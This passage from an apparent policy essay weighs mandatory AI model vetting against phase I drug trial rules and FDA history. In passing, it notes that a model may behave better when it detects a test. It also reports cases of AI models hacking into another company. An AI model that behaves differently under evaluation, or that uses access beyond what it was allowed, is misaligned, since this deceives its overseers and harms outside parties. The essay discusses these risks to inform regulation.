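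Officials can also abuse a power to refuse. Londoño argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models turned a voluntary scheme into a licensing system in disguise, without published criteria or any way to appeal. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, discussed with Lawfare in May 2026 why the executive branch has no clear legal authority to make vetting mandatory. Congress could grant that authority and require officials to give reasons, as Londoño wants.

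A regulator also needs staff who can judge what companies send it. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) supports mandatory vetting but points out that the federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million, too little to assess them systematically. If the centre had to approve models tomorrow, it might have to rely on developers' own tests or delay models only because it had no time to examine them.

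### Should a threshold have a review date?

Rules can outlast the reasons for them. Trials kept using the 3+3 after the arrival of drugs it did not suit, and companies typically took six years to resolve the FDA's requirements to study a dose again. Drug law also changed slowly. *Certified Safe* recounts how Congress strengthened the FDA in 1938, after a medicine containing a chemical used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people. The new law gave the agency only 60 days to block an unsafe drug. Congress did not extend this to 180 days or require trials of whether drugs work until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. A fixed review date might make it possible to correct an AI threshold without waiting for a disaster.

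However, the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves have been too easy to revise. Google DeepMind's plan to test at every sixfold increase in effective computing power lasted nine months. A review date would also give companies a regular chance to lobby for weaker rules. Haldane and Madouros warn that each revision makes a rulebook longer. The international banking agreement grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 347 in 2004 and 616 in 2010.

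A review date is therefore most useful for numbers that governments set, and least useful for promises that companies can already change at will. The old number should stay in force until the regulator publishes reasons for a new one, so that delay or disagreement doesn't abolish the rule. Keeping the number out of the main law also helps. Schuett and colleagues note that legislation usually takes the longest to update, and that the European Commission can amend some details of EU laws through delegated acts, without a new law. The regulator could review the number early if a model below the threshold turned out to have the dangerous ability the threshold was meant to catch.

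### Where the comparison fails

Patients in a phase I trial take different doses of the same drug, and toxicity almost always rises with the dose, so the CRM can use results at one dose to estimate the risk at another. A new AI model is partly a new product, and it can be both more capable and better behaved than the last one. A developer can learn a great deal about one model by testing it thousands of times, but has only a handful of models from which to learn how danger changes between generations. Statisticians can also use thousands of completed phase I trials to see how a design performs. AI has no similar record, so a forecast like the one in the example deserves less trust than a CRM's estimates.

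Most phase I trials count only the toxicities that appear in the first few weeks, which is often too short even for cancer drugs. An AI model may do no visible harm until someone finds a new use for it months after release. It may also behave better when it detects a test, which no drug can do. The time-to-event CRM can allow for slow side effects, but it requires a reasonable estimate of how long they take to appear, and nobody has such an estimate for harms from AI.

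A company that tests a cancer drug has to satisfy an outside regulator and an ethics board before it treats the first patient, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own tests and thresholds. Governments can change this, so this difference is a poor reason to dismiss the comparison. It may even be a reason to take the comparison more seriously, since the FDA's history shows that a regulator with strong powers can still leave much undone.

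Consent is much harder to reproduce with AI. A patient in a phase I trial agrees to the risk and may benefit from the drug, but AI may harm people who have never used it. Forlini reports that OpenAI's models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar cases involving its own models. The physician adds that drug trials are designed to detect accidental harm, not ways someone might use a product as a weapon. If 100,000 amateurs try to get dangerous help from a model and one in 1,000 can, about 100 will succeed, and any of them can publish the method for others to copy.

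Harm from a drug is also easier to stop than harm from an AI model. In 1937, the FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine. No agency could recover every copy of a model that people around the world have downloaded.

Phase I investigators accept serious side effects in 20% to 33% of patients because those patients are very ill and have agreed to take part. The tolerable rate for a catastrophic attack on the public is so close to zero that no practical number of tests could show that a model meets it. Regulators would therefore also need other evidence, such as how well a developer protects its models from theft and how quickly it can detect misuse.
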